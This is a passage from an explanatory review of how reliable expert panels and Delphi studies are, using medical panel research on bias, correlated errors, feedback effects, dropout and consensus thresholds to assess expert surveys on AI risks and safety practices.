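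These studies don't show which specialists were right. Vascular surgeons may overrate surgery because it is their livelihood, or they may know better than internists what surgery can achieve. Either would lead to the same ratings, so telling them apart requires evidence on how patients fared.

If AI panels behave similarly, people who test models will rate testing items higher than other panelists do, people who work on security will rate security items higher, and developers' employees will give lower ratings to any criteria their employer could fail. Including all three groups would not necessarily cancel out these leanings, because each affects different items.

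### Would another panel of the same kind agree?

The studies above compare different kinds of experts. Shekelle, Kahan and colleagues (1998), in *The Reproducibility of a Method to Identify the Overuse and Underuse*, asked how much results vary between panels of the same kind. They selected experts at random within each specialty from those nominated by specialty societies, and formed three panels of nine for coronary revascularisation, which restores blood flow to the heart, and three panels of nine for hysterectomy. The three panels for each procedure rated identical scenarios independently.

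| Judgment | Agreement between panels | Three-way kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Heart procedure inappropriate or not | 94–96% | 0.52 |
| Heart procedure necessary or not | 92–93% | 0.83 |
| Hysterectomy inappropriate or not | 70–88% | 0.51 |

Two panels can agree on 95% of scenarios and still have a kappa of only 0.52 if they rarely use one of the two categories. Suppose each panel calls 5% of scenarios inappropriate. Even if they chose those scenarios at random, they would agree on 90.5% of all scenarios, mostly because both would usually say "not inappropriate". Agreement of 95% is about halfway between that chance level and perfect agreement, so kappa is 0.47.

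When Shekelle and colleagues applied each panel's criteria to real patients, the proportion of cases classed as inappropriate varied by 100%, while the proportion classed as necessary varied by only 20%. A hospital could therefore appear to perform twice as many unjustified operations under one panel's criteria as under another's. They concluded that the criteria might be useful for comparing populations but should not by themselves direct the care of individual patients.

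Lawson, Gibbons and colleagues, including Shekelle, reviewed the research on the method in *The appropriateness method has acceptable reliability and validity* (2012) and reached the conclusion stated in the title. The two conclusions are compatible, since a method can be reliable enough to show that surgeons in one region operate too often without being reliable enough to decide whether a particular patient needs surgery. Certifying a particular AI model is more like deciding about the patient, and a small difference between panels could matter a great deal if few models fail.

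Different groups sometimes agree closely. Campbell (1998), in *Quality indicators for general practice*, had 47 health authority managers and 57 GPs rate 240 indicators of the quality of a medical practice. Thirty-six indicators got a median of 8 or 9 out of 9, and the two groups gave identical ratings to 83% of those. That figure excludes the other 204 indicators, on which managers and doctors may have disagreed far more.

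Their agreement also didn't make the list complete. Health authorities and the NHS Executive had supplied the indicators, and none of these covered communication, the care of acute illness, health outcomes or patients' own evaluations. Campbell called the resulting indicators "very partial measures of quality". Adding doctors as voters did not fill those gaps, because they were rating an existing list.

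### Bias and representation

Groups can disagree without being biased. Some checklist questions are mainly factual, such as whether a security measure would stop a skilled thief from copying a model. Others depend on values, such as how much risk the public should bear for a more useful product. A developer and a parent may answer the second question differently because the risk affects them differently, and neither answer could be proved wrong on technical grounds.

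A panel can openly include people who represent particular interests. *Assessment of the appropriateness of the i-CONSENT guidelines recommendations* describes a 14-member panel on helping people understand medical studies before they agree to take part. It had five patient representatives, three investigators, three ethics experts, two people from the pharmaceutical industry and one regulator. The patient representatives were there to give patients' views, so it would be odd to call that bias.

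The panel would be biased if its organisers had picked patients known to share the industry's opinions, or had presented the result as the neutral finding of 14 scientists. Similarly, a group that campaigns for strict regulation may build an AI checklist from the items that a panel of like-minded people considers essential. Readers can allow for that if the group describes the panel accurately, but not if it calls the list "the expert consensus".

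Funding raises similar questions. Two chiropractic organisations paid for RAND's studies of spinal manipulation. The mixed panel's ratings were unenthusiastic, so the money probably didn't buy a favourable result. But funders can also influence which question researchers ask, and panelists' declarations of interests would not reveal that.

Panels often leave out the people who bear the consequences. The mixed panel on back pain included no patients, and it did not consider patients' preferences in its ratings, such as whether they would rather have manipulation or bed rest. An AI panel without teachers or nurses may likewise judge a safeguard without knowing how people work around it. The small focus group that reviewed Larasati and colleagues' trust scale added two influences that had not come from the research literature.

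Even so, there is little evidence that including such people improves the result. Fretheim, Schünemann and Oxman (2006), in *Improving the use of research evidence in guideline development*, recommend including consumers in panels that write medical guidelines, but they base this on logic and other organisations' experience. The review of comparative studies they cite found too little evidence to show what consumer involvement achieves or how best to arrange it.

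### When ten experts count as two

Agreement among ten people is weaker evidence that they are right if they trained in the same laboratory and read the same papers than if they reached their views separately. A mistake in those papers could have misled all ten. Nasa and colleagues call this problem homogeneity bias and say it produces artificial consensus. They add that authority can have a similar effect even in anonymous panels if members can see one another's institutions.

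Statisticians can express the loss as an effective sample size. Suppose n panelists each estimate how important an item is, their errors have equal variance s², and the errors of any two panelists correlate at r. The variance of their average is

(s² / n) × (1 + (n − 1)r)

With independent errors r is zero and the variance is s²/n. The effective size is the number of independent panelists whose average would be equally precise:

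effective size = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

For ten panelists with r = 0.3, this is 10/3.7, or 2.7.

| Panelists | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| 20 | 20 | 6.9 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 2.0 |

Adding similar people soon stops helping, because a panel can never be equivalent to more than 1/r independent panelists, where r is the correlation between panelists' errors. At a correlation of 0.3, a hundred panelists are equivalent to barely more than three independent ones. Adding five people whose errors are unrelated to the panel's would help more than adding ninety more of the same kind.

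Lawshe's test also assumes that judges vote independently, so nine or more votes out of ten should arise by chance only 1.1% of the time. Suppose the ten judges come from two laboratories, five from each, and all vote with their laboratory. If each laboratory's view is in effect a coin toss, the item gets all ten votes a quarter of the time. The average correlation between pairs of judges is then 0.44, which gives the panel an effective size of two independent judges.

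Carpenter and colleagues point out that many panel studies also treat every rating as an independent observation, although one person's ratings of many scenarios are correlated. This generally makes the results look more precise than they are. In their first-round model, the variances imply a correlation of about 0.19 between one participant's ratings. By the same formula, 64 ratings from one person carry about as much information about the profession's general leaning as single ratings from five people. A panel of ten experts who supply 640 ratings therefore provides much less information about that leaning than 640 independent ratings would.

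It is hard to know r for a panel because r measures how correlated the experts' errors are, and their ratings look the same whether they agree because they share a mistake or because they are all right. Organisers can only look for reasons to expect shared mistakes, such as a common employer, funder, teacher or reading list. The table is a rough guide to how much those ties could matter, and it can't give a panel's "true" size precisely.

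### Which questions need experts

A panel needs members who can judge whether an encryption standard protects a model's files, or whether a test could miss a model's knowledge of biological weapons. Randomly chosen members of the public would have to guess or trust whoever briefed them. People with the relevant skills may share an employer or a teacher simply because few places teach the subject.

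Expertise doesn't guarantee a careful reading of the evidence. Fretheim and colleagues cite a study which found that clinical experts' recommendations on heart attacks often contradicted the combined results of randomised trials. Another study looked at people who write medical reviews, and found that those with more expertise had stronger opinions beforehand, spent less time on the review and used less systematic methods. Both studies are about medicine, where trials can show that an expert is wrong. AI safety has fewer such checks, so its experts may hold mistaken opinions for longer.

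At the time of that review, Britain's National Institute for Health and Clinical Excellence let subject experts take full part in its guideline groups' discussions, but not vote or help decide the final wording. This was a sensible compromise. An AI panel could adapt it by having security engineers judge whether a safeguard would stop theft, and having a wider group decide whether a developer without that safeguard should be allowed to release the model.

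Fretheim and colleagues report that mixed groups often perform better than uniform ones, but that conflict between members can make them perform worse. They also report that reliability falls quickly below about six members and improves little above about 12, so organisers cannot keep adding seats to represent every interest.

### Better selection and reporting

Quotas are the simplest remedy. *SEaRCH™ expert panel process* describes RAND panels as having five academics and four practising clinicians, chosen so that no specialty dominates. An AI panel might limit the number of members from developers, testing firms and campaign groups. However, quotas only balance the divisions that organisers think of, so panel members from nine different institutions may still all have studied under the same professor.

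A public selection procedure reduces the organisers' influence. For *Evaluating the Quality of Colorectal Cancer Care*, researchers advertised places on a German panel through medical societies and online. They chose 14 experts from 77 applications using criteria set in advance, and drew lots between equally qualified candidates. Two patient representatives joined them, and every member declared conflicts of interest in writing. No radiation oncologist applied, which the organisers might not have noticed without fixed criteria. The specialty's society then nominated one to advise the panel.

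Declarations don't change the votes, but they help readers interpret them, especially alongside results for each subgroup. In the opening example, 80% of experts considered outside testing essential, but that included everyone from testing firms and only half of the others. Subgroups of four or five are too small for precise comparisons, but a split like that would be a reason to ask more people from outside the industry.

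Bock and colleagues' study shows how much a breakdown of the votes by group could add. One proposed indicator was whether patients had obtained a second opinion before a joint replacement. In the final round, 63% of the panel, or five of eight people, rated it relevant. The threshold was 75%, so one more vote would have kept it. The panel included orthopaedic surgeons, who have an obvious stake in the indicator, but the published results give a single percentage for everyone, so readers can't tell whether the surgeons supported it.

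Patients or users can also contribute without sitting on the panel. *The impact of patient preferences and costs* collected preference data from a large sample of chiropractic patients, presented the data to panels of clinicians and researchers along with cost data, and asked the panels to rate the treatments again. A survey can include far more people than a panel, but respondents cannot object if the panel misreads their answers.

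Running parallel panels is the only way to measure directly how much a result depends on who sits on the panel. It at least doubles the work, so it makes most sense for checklists with serious consequences, such as blocking a model's release. How organisers recruit the panels affects what the comparison measures. Shekelle and colleagues drew all three panels for each procedure from the same societies' nominations and gave them the same scenarios. Their figures therefore show how much results vary with which nominees are chosen, but not what would have happened if different bodies had nominated the experts or each panel had written its own list.

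For an AI checklist, it would be better to recruit two panels through different channels and have each list hazards before seeing the other's work. The overlap would also give a rough estimate of how many hazards both had missed, by the method ecologists use to count fish. If one panel listed 20 hazards, the other listed 15, and 10 appeared on both lists, the estimated total would be 20 × 15 / 10 = 30. The panels would have found 25 between them, so about five would be missing from both lists. If the panels' members had learned from the same sources, the lists would overlap more and the estimate would be too low.

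## How can the rounds, feedback and voting rules of a Delphi study produce false agreement?

A Delphi study can report strong agreement when hardly anyone has changed their mind. Suppose 30 experts are building an AI safety checklist, and 18 of them (60%) support the item "An outside body tested the model before release". The organisers tell everyone how the group voted, and three opponents change their votes, which raises support to 70%. Three of the nine remaining opponents then drop out. In the final vote, 21 of 27 experts (78%) support the item, so it passes the organisers' 75% threshold.

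The three who switched may have learned something from the others, or they may just have disliked being in the minority. The three who left didn't change their views. Nobody cheated, and the organisers may have chosen the panel well, but the agreement is still partly false because some of it comes from the procedure rather than from what the experts think.

### Before anyone votes

In a classic Delphi study, the panel proposes the items. Many organisers now write the list themselves and ask the panel to rate it. This saves a round but risks anchoring, which Nasa and colleagues describe as panelists relying too heavily on the initial statements or early results instead of assessing the question independently. For example, a panelist who receives 40 items on testing and documentation will probably think about those topics rather than ones the list omits.

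In two studies, panels treated a pre-written list very differently. In *Guidance List for repOrting Bibliometric AnaLyses (GLOBAL)*, Ng, Liu and colleagues (2026) developed a checklist for statistical studies of academic publications. Their online survey listed 32 items, nearly all from earlier literature, with boxes for comments. The panel's comments in that round led to one new item.

Du Mont, Kosa and colleagues (2015), in *Determining Possible Professionals and Respective Roles and Responsibilities*, also began with a literature review, but they had 26 experts discuss the list in person for a day. The experts were planning a hospital programme for abused older people. Their suggestions, and items the team later added from notes of the discussion, expanded the list from 109 items to 260. Eight of the 22 types of professional in the final programme, including pharmacists and family doctors,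 were not on the original list.

The subjects are too different to show that a discussion works better than a comment box, and the GLOBAL list may have been nearly complete already. But a systematic review had missed more than a third of the professionals that Du Mont and colleagues' panel eventually wanted, so receiving few suggestions doesn't show that there was little to add.

The wording of an item can also produce agreement. "An outside body tested the model before release" sounds hard to oppose. "Developers must delay release until an outside body has finished its tests" describes a similar policy but mentions the delay, so it would probably get fewer votes.

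Beiderbeck, Frevel and colleagues held 17 drafting sessions to write 15 statements about the effects of COVID-19 on European football (*Preparing, conducting, and analyzing Delphi surveys*, 2021). To reduce framing and anchoring, they showed panelists two arguments for and two against each statement, and asked for comments on both sides. This is sensible, although the organisers still choose the arguments.

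Desirability also causes a social problem. Nasa and colleagues warn that panelists may endorse whatever seems professionally or ethically proper, even if they privately disagree. For example, an AI researcher may not want to oppose a safety measure, even anonymously.

The other problem is that people tend to think the things they want are more likely to happen, a tendency that Ecken and colleagues examined in Delphi forecasts in 2011. Irene Jillson's study of American drug policy, in Linstone and Turoff's collection *The Delphi Method* (1975), asked panelists to rate how desirable each objective was and, separately, how feasible. On five objectives that the panel considered desirable, nonexperts most often answered that the objective was feasible, while self-rated policy experts most often answered that it "may or may not be feasible". Jillson suggests that the nonexperts may have been too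 optimistic. A single rating of "importance" would have hidden the difference between the two groups.

An AI panel could likewise rate separately whether outside testing is desirable and whether it would catch dangerous models.

### The pull of the group's answer

Between rounds, organisers usually send panelists the group's average or a chart of the votes. Researchers have tested how strongly this feedback influences people by sending panels false results, as Cyphert and Gant did in 1971. OBrien (1978), in *The Delphi Technique and Educational Planning*, cites three studies in which the panel's average moved towards the false feedback. He concluded that Delphi could "modify or guide opinion as well as collect consensus about it".

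Scheibe, Skutsch and Schofer describe one such experiment in Linstone and Turoff's collection. Twenty-one members of a transport planning class rated nine goals for a hypothetical new transport link on a nine-point scale. After the first round, the researchers falsified the chart and average for the goal of keeping construction and running costs low, so that the group seemed to care much less about that goal than it did.

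Some participants lowered their ratings. Before the third round they saw the group's real second-round ratings, and their own ratings then rose almost to their original level. Scheibe and colleagues thought that participants felt free to return to their original view because the group seemed to be moving back towards it.

The experiment involved one goal and a small class, with no comparison group that received accurate figures for the same goal, so it is weak evidence about the size of the effect. But later experiments have also shifted panels' answers by showing them false results, and extra rounds made the effect stronger. The partial recovery suggests that accurate feedback can undo much of the effect of false feedback, though a panel that votes only twice would have no chance to recover.

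Most organisers report results accurately, but even accurate results can draw people towards the majority. Mulgrave and Ducanis, in the same collection, gave 98 graduate students, most of them teachers, the group's median and the range containing the middle half of the answers. They reported results for the most and least dogmatic students. In the second round, these students changed between half and three-quarters of their answers outside that range, depending on the type of question and the student's dogmatism, but fewer than a third of those inside it.

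Some of this movement is reasonable, since a student who has badly misjudged the number of farms in the United States should consider 97 other estimates. But the students also changed 59 to 72% of their outlying answers about what people's values ought to be, a subject on which the researchers considered every student fully qualified. Other people's votes can't correct a value judgment the way they can correct a factual estimate, though hearing their reasons might.

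Participants may also conform without being persuaded. In Scheibe and colleagues' class, those who moved most towards the most popular rating tended to be less satisfied with the process and to get less from the feedback. The researchers worried that anonymity made it easy to give in "only on paper" and keep the original opinion. They partly blamed their own rushed procedure, which showed participants mostly charts and few written reasons. A developer's employee who conforms like this may vote for a checklist item and then argue against it at work.

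Feedback seems to help more when it includes relevant facts. In *The Delphi Method, IV* (Dalkey, Brown and Cochran, 1970), two groups answered 20 general knowledge questions and could then revise their answers. Giving them more detail about how the group had answered did not improve accuracy, but adding a relevant fact did. For the outside-testing item, organisers could send panelists one case in which outside testers found something the developer had missed and one in which they found nothing.

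### Who is left to vote

Delphi studies take weeks or months, and some panelists drop out along the way. OBrien mentions one study that lost about 80% of its panel, and two others in which only about 30% of questionnaires came back. Modern studies often do better, but dropout can still affect the result. Nasa and colleagues point out that those who leave may be busier, less interested or more inclined to disagree than those who stay.

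If only opponents of an item drop out between rounds, agreement rises without anyone changing their mind. Du Mont and colleagues had 26 panelists in their first round and 21 in their second. Suppose 17 of the 26 had supported an item, which is 65%. If the five who left were all opponents, support would have risen to 17 out of 21, or 81%, and the item would have passed an 80% threshold. There is no evidence that this happened.

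Panels usually settle the easy items early, which makes this worse. Du Mont and colleagues' second round covered new items and those on which the full panel had not reached consensus, so the smaller panel decided the most contested questions.

Organisers can easily check for this by comparing the first-round votes of people who left with those of people who stayed. They can also report the final result as a share of everyone who started, counting each missing person as a vote against the item. An item that still passes under that assumption did not pass because of dropout. The outside-testing item gets 70% by this method, so it fails a 75% rule.

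### Where the line falls

Suppose the 27 remaining experts rate the outside-testing item from 1 to 9. Five give it a 9, six an 8, ten a 7 and six a lower rating. The table applies several rules to these ratings. The last column adds back the three experts who left, on the assumption that they would also have rated it low.

| Rule for keeping the item | 27 who voted | All 30 |
|---|---|---|
| At least 70% rate it 7 to 9 | 78%, keep | 70%, keep |
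| At least 75% rate it 7 to 9 | 78%, keep | 70%, drop |
| At least 80% rate it 7 to 9 | 78%, drop | 70%, drop |
| At least 75% rate it 8 or 9 | 41%, drop | 37%, drop |
| Median rating of 7 or more | 7, keep | 7, keep |

Each rule is defensible, so organisers who choose one after seeing the votes can keep or drop the item as they please. Even honest organisers can do this. If they believe in outside testing and see 78% agreement, they may come to think that an 80% threshold was a little too strict.

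Researchers usually justify an agreement threshold by pointing out that others use it. Ng and colleagues chose 80% and cited a 2014 review by Diamond and colleagues for the more common figure of 75%. Following convention is a reasonable way to stop a team from picking whichever threshold suits it, but it does not show that 75% agreement is enough for a particular decision. A panel choosing topics for a voluntary guide could accept less agreement than one deciding which failures should block a model's release.

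A limit on the spread of ratings can exclude an item that every expert supports. Du Mont and colleagues used a five-point scale and initially kept an item if its average was at least 4 and its interquartile range, the spread of the middle half of the ratings, was less than 1. If 13 of their 26 experts had rated an item 4 and the other 13 had rated it 5, its interquartile range would have been exactly 1 and the item would have failed.

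In the second round, Du Mont and colleagues also kept items that at least 80% of panelists rated 4 or 5. That was sensible, since it would have kept an item like this one. But a second way to pass can only increase the number of items kept, so readers need to know whether a team planned it before the first vote.

The choice of rating scale also affects the level of consensus, as Lange and colleagues found in 2020. One reason is that organisers have to decide which points on the scale count as support. In Du Mont and colleagues' survey, a rating of 4 meant "somewhat agree", but the team interpreted an average of 4 or more as "important to very important". An expert who somewhat agrees that coroners matter to a programme may not consider them important to it.

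### Evidence in Delphi's favour

These problems don't make Delphi worse than the alternatives. Ordinary committees share most of them, also have members who dominate the discussion, and usually keep no record of how opinions changed. Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed the experiments in 1999 and found that Delphi groups did better than ordinary discussion groups in five studies, worse in one and the same in two. Compared with a simple average of answers from people who never interacted, Delphi groups did better in twelve studies, worse in two and the same in two.

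The comparison with simple averages tests the effect of feedback. If feedback only pulled everyone toward the middle, people would agree more, but the group's answer would be about as accurate as before. The improvement in accuracy suggests that people who are guessing change their answers more than people who know.

Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi beats other structured methods, and they cautioned that laboratory versions differ a lot from real ones. They thought a Delphi study run as its inventors intended might do better than the experiments suggest.

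Earlier reviewers were harsher. Sackman (1974), in *Delphi Assessment*, concluded that conventional Delphi was unreliable and unvalidated, and that better-designed questionnaires should replace it. RAND, where Delphi began, published his critique. According to OBrien, Delphi's co-inventor Olaf Helmer called the critique "singularly vituperative". OBrien found the comparisons mixed. In one, groups worked on a problem that needed a technically accurate solution, and Delphi produced the lowest quality of the three methods tested. Rowe and Wright's tally deserves more weight because they had two more decades of research to draw on.

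O'Brien also questioned how much anonymity matters. Of 19 studies that compared anonymous questionnaires with signed ones, 13 found no difference in the answers, and most of the other six concluded that the difference had little practical importance. But these were ordinary surveys, and people may care more about anonymity when colleagues or competitors will see them disagree.

The way organisers present feedback may matter less than critics fear, at least for items that most experts already support. MacLennan and colleagues compared feedback methods in a randomised trial published in 2018 and found no evidence that the choice affected the results. However, their panelists agreed strongly from the start, so there was little disagreement for feedback to change, and the trial is much weaker evidence about contested items. It also compared kinds of feedback, so it can't show that feedback in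 general has no effect.

For safety checklists, the main limitation of the favourable evidence is that accuracy can be tested only on questions with a known answer, such as the number of farms in the United States. Experimenters can't look up whether outside testing is essential to AI safety. Dalkey and Rourke (1971), in *Experimental Assessment of Delphi Procedures with Group Value Judgments*, found that value judgments converged about as much as factual ones and took this as support for using Delphi on both. This result shows that the procedure runs smoothly on questions of value. But answers to factual questions can converge because the group is getting closer to the truth, and nobody can check whether that is happening when a group votes on what a checklist should require.

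### Stability across rounds

Some researchers stop a Delphi study when the answers stop changing, whether or not the panel agrees. Scheibe and colleagues proposed a simple measure for this. For each rating on the scale, count how many people chose it in one round and how many in the next, and take the difference, ignoring the sign. Then

change = (sum of the differences) / (2 × number of panelists)

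The sum of the differences is divided by twice the number of participants because one person who moves from a 6 to a 7 changes the counts for both ratings. For the goal of making the transport link as safe as possible, the differences between the first two rounds added up to 12, so with 21 participants the change was 12/42, or 28.6%. Between the second and third rounds it was 4/42, or 9.5%. Scheibe and colleagues treated anything below 15% as stable because about that share of participants moved away from the most popular rating between rounds anyway.

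The measure is especially useful because researchers can use it to identify settled disagreement. If half the panel rates outside testing 9 and the other half rates it 2, round after round, the result is stable and shows that the experts are divided. Researchers who stop only at consensus would push those experts through more rounds or drop the item. Nasa and colleagues argue that researchers should report lasting disagreement as carefully as agreement, since it often marks the questions that most need research.

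Stable ratings don't show that the panel is right, or even that the procedure didn't influence its views. Ratings of the goal with the falsified feedback changed by 38% between the first two rounds, more than for any other goal. In the next round they changed by 14%, just little enough to count as stable, although they still showed traces of the false figures.

A group can also look stable while its members change their minds. If ten people move from 3 to 8 and ten others move from 8 to 3, the measure is zero. Small changes can also affect the result. In the outside-testing example, three of 30 experts switched sides after the first round. If nobody else changed their rating, the change was 10%, which counts as stable, but support for the item rose from 60% to 70%.

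Groups' decisions may also take more rounds to stabilise than organisers allow. *The Delphi Technique* (1986), an experiment with six rounds, found that they became stable after the fourth. For this reason, Nasa and colleagues criticise studies that fix the number of rounds in advance. But every extra round gives panelists another chance to leave and another look at the majority's opinion. OBrien also cites two studies in which agreement faded as the gap between rounds grew. Asking panelists to rate the final items again a few months later, without showing them the group's answers, would take little extra work and would show how much of the agreement had lasted.

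### What ACCORD requires

Readers can detect few of these problems if the organisers publish only the final list. According to *ACCORD guideline for reporting consensus-based methods in biomedical research and clinical practice*, the plan for a new reporting standard, studies often failed to explain how they defined consensus or chose their panelists. The standard, *ACCORD (ACcurate COnsensus Reporting Document)* (Gattrell and colleagues, 2024), is a 35-item checklist for reporting medical studies that use any consensus method, including Delphi.

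Among other things, ACCORD requires authors to report how they recruited the panel, where the initial items came from, what feedback panelists received and what level of agreement counted as consensus. They should also report how many people took part in each round, which items they dropped or changed, and any departures from their original plan.

Its developers used a Delphi study themselves, and their figures show why the number of participants in each round matters. They recruited 72 panelists, of whom 58 completed the first round, 54 the second and 51 the third, so the final votes came from 71% of the people recruited. The developers published these numbers, so readers can take the losses into account.

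ACCORD governs reporting, not quality, so a study can meet every requirement and still use a leading question or a poorly chosen threshold. Following it doesn't guarantee clarity either. Ng and colleagues say they followed ACCORD, and they registered their protocol 18 months before the first vote and published their panel's combined ratings. But they label ratings of 1 to 3 "essential" and 7 to 9 "non-essential", and then say that an item qualified for inclusion if 80% of its ratings were between 7 and 9. Read literally, this means the panel kept the items it considered least necessary. It is almost certainly a slip in the description, and readers can check it against the published data.

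For the outside-testing item, a report that met ACCORD's requirements would include the 75% threshold, the feedback panelists saw and the fall from 30 voters to 27. A reader could then work out that support from the original panel might be only 70%. The reader would also need the earlier votes of the three panelists who left to learn that they had all opposed the item.

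## How sound are the expert panels that have judged AI risks and safety practices?

The main expert panels on AI are good evidence of what specialists worry about and which safety measures they favour, but much weaker evidence of what a checklist should contain. The organisers wrote nearly all the items the experts rated, and no panel had to say which measures are essential for a developer.

Three studies matter most. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Jonas Schuett and colleagues, 2023) surveyed experts on 50 safety practices for leading AI companies. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of what people can.) *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asked about thresholds, the points at which a model's abilities, its risks or the computing power behind it should trigger extra precautions. *Prioritization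 of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reported an MIT-led Delphi study of the 24 risks in MIT's taxonomy.

| | 2023 survey | Thresholds survey | MIT Delphi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invited | 92 | 379 | 826 tracked, plus an unknown number |
| Took part | 51 (55%) | 166 (44%) | 272, including 163 of the 826 (20%) |
| Rounds | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Items | 50 practices | 98 statements | 24 risks |
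| Source of the items | The researchers | The researchers, with outside feedback | MIT's existing taxonomy |
| Consensus rule | None | None | 90% within a point of the median, and a majority on it |
| Result | All 50 endorsed on average | Most endorsed, some rejected | Every risk given at least a 5% chance of catastrophe |

### Fifty practices, fifty endorsements

The 2023 respondents came from AI companies, universities and civil society, and on average they agreed with every practice. Ninety-eight percent agreed with each of the following: outside audits of models, risk assessments before release, tests for dangerous capabilities, restrictions on how people may use a model, and red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. This was useful to know at the time because companies had published few safety policies and could have dismissed such ideas as fringe demands.

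The panel accepted all 50 practices, so the only selection took place earlier, when the researchers chose which practices to include. If they had written 80 sensible practices, the panel might well have approved all 80. Because the panel rejected nothing, readers also can't tell whether it would have rejected a useless practice.

"Endorsed on average" is also a low bar. The scale ran from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). If 30 of 100 panelists strongly agree with a practice and the other 70 have no view either way, the average is 0.6, and the practice counts as endorsed even though most of the panel did not endorse it. The most popular practices did far better than that, but the average alone would not show the difference.

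Two reviewers rated the paper highly in *Unjournal evaluation of towards best practices in AGI safety* but raised similar doubts. They questioned how the researchers chose the respondents and statements, and pointed out that agreeing with a practice in the abstract differs from carrying it out. The survey is now mainly of historical interest because the experts answered before AI agents could work on their own for hours at a time.

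### From "agree" to "essential"

Lawshe's content validity ratio is twice the share of experts who rate an item essential, minus one, so a share of 98% gives 0.96. If 98% of the 51 experts had called outside audits essential, the item would have passed his test easily. But they agreed only that companies should have such audits, and "somewhat agree" counted as full agreement. This is a weaker standard, because an expert can somewhat agree with dozens of practices while considering only five of them essential.

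The thresholds survey shows how much the conversion depends on which answers count as agreement. Respondents gave an average of 1.28 to the statement that accredited third parties should check whether a model has crossed a threshold. At least 64% (1.28/2) must have agreed, which is the share if everyone who agreed did so strongly and everyone else was neutral. At least 28% must have *strongly* agreed, which is the share if everyone else somewhat agreed.

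| Judgment | Share | CVR-like value |
|---|---|---|
| Companies should have outside audits: somewhat or strongly agree (2023) | 98% | 0.96 |
| Accredited third parties should check thresholds: somewhat or strongly agree | At least 64% | At least 0.28 |
| The same statement: strongly agree | At least 28% | At least −0.44 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks are among my top three concerns (MIT) | 26.8% | −0.46 |

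None of these is a real CVR, because none of the panels was asked Lawshe's question. The last row especially understates support, because each expert on the MIT panel could pick at most three of the 24 risks, so the average risk could not have been picked by more than 12.5% of the panel. But this was one of the few questions that made experts leave something out, and the near-unanimity seen elsewhere disappeared. The top five concerns were each picked by between 21% and 27% of the panel.

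A checklist team could use the same method by giving experts all 50 practices from 2023 and asking which ten should block a release if a company had not carried them out. The experts would presumably leave out most of the 50, and the team would learn something from which ones they left out.

### The thresholds survey

Respondents to Schuett and colleagues' survey opposed letting AI companies set thresholds alone (−1.43), letting governments set them alone (−0.42) and having a single threshold for training compute, the computing power used to train a model (−0.53). These rejections are reassuring because they show that respondents weren't approving whatever they read. They are partly a result of the survey's design, because the list included rival answers to the same question and few people could agree with all of them. Other panels could easily include rival answers too.

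The survey also shows how much an item's wording can matter. Support averaged 1.28 for accredited third parties but only 0.46 for "unaccredited or accredited third-party auditors", which was among the five statements on which respondents disagreed most. The earlier example, "An outside body tested the model before release", does not mention accreditation. Experts might approve it while disagreeing about whether the outside body must be accredited, which determines who can do the testing.

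Of the 379 people invited, 268 belonged to a network of AI policy experts run by the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, and the other 111 were researchers from outside it. Of those who gave a location, 61% came from the United States, Britain or France. Every question was optional, and as people tired, the number answering fell from about 160 for the first set of statements to about 113 for the last. The final results, on how thresholds should change as models improve, therefore come from about 30% of those invited. The published flow chart also has a small error, since its 116 completers and 55 non-completers add up to 171 people instead of 166.

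Private-sector respondents disagreed with the others on some important points. On average, they leaned slightly against using training compute to select models for further scrutiny (−0.17), while the others favoured it (0.79). They also leaned against separate thresholds for open models, which anyone can download (−0.42, compared with 0.52 for the others).

But these comparisons may be based on very few people. All five private-sector averages that Schuett and colleagues report are multiples of one-twelfth, and all five of the others are multiples of one thirty-third. Groups of 12 and 33 would produce that pattern. Larger groups could too, but that is less likely. The researchers also warn that the imbalance between sectors may have affected the comparison.

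A bigger limitation is that Schuett and colleagues never asked in their survey whether thresholds are a good idea. They acknowledge that the survey may have implied this, and that its questions about compute and capabilities may have steered people towards properties of the model. To look for blind spots, they ran a public consultation with open questions, which drew 45 people. Fourteen of them wanted thresholds to reflect where a system is used and how many people it reaches, and five suggested thresholds based on economic impact. The consultation closed about two weeks after the survey opened, so the experts never got a full list of these suggestions to rate. Running the consultation first would have provided items for the survey.

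The respondents themselves were lukewarm about basing risk thresholds on expert opinion, giving it an average rating of 0.63, about the same as borrowing thresholds from other industries. They were much surer that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set (1.54).

### Who joined the MIT panel

Saeri and colleagues recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, a far larger panel than most Delphi studies have, and 214 (79%) completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. They also set a clear rule for who qualified, which many Delphi organisers do not. People needed two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk and governance.

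The weak point is recruitment. The team emailed experts from its own database, asked participants to nominate colleagues, let people nominate themselves through a public form, and advertised through professional networks. It could track responses only for the first two methods, where 163 of 826 people (20%) completed the survey. The response rate for the other two is unknown because nobody knows how many people saw the invitation.

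Worried experts have more reason to spend hours rating catastrophes, so they may be overrepresented on the panel. If half the experts in the field were worried, and they were twice as likely to join as the rest, two-thirds of the panel would be worried. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this problem and add that domain experts tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do.

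The panel also leaned towards certain regions and employers. Among those who gave the information, 79% were in North America or Europe, and 45% worked at universities. Two people lived in Africa, nine worked for frontier AI companies and twelve worked for governments. The experts judged AI users and the public most vulnerable to nearly every risk, but panel members needed professional knowledge of AI risk, so a nurse or call-centre worker without it could not have joined.

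Many of the panelists are among the paper's 188 authors. Co-authorship is a fair reward for their work, but it makes a large part of the field less likely to criticise a study it helped produce. Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the research and reviewed the design, and two authors work there. Saeri and colleagues say the bank had no influence on the data or analysis, and the core team declares no competing interests.

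### Specialists rating their own subjects

Experts rated the severity of a risk only if they said they had expertise in it. This kept people from guessing about subjects they didn't know, but the groups varied widely in size. There were 163 self-declared specialists in lack of transparency in AI systems, 120 in dangerous capabilities, 80 in power centralisation and 34 in environmental harm. These figures match the numbers at the start of the study, so if people dropped out at the same rate in every subject, only about 27 specialists in environmental harm finished.

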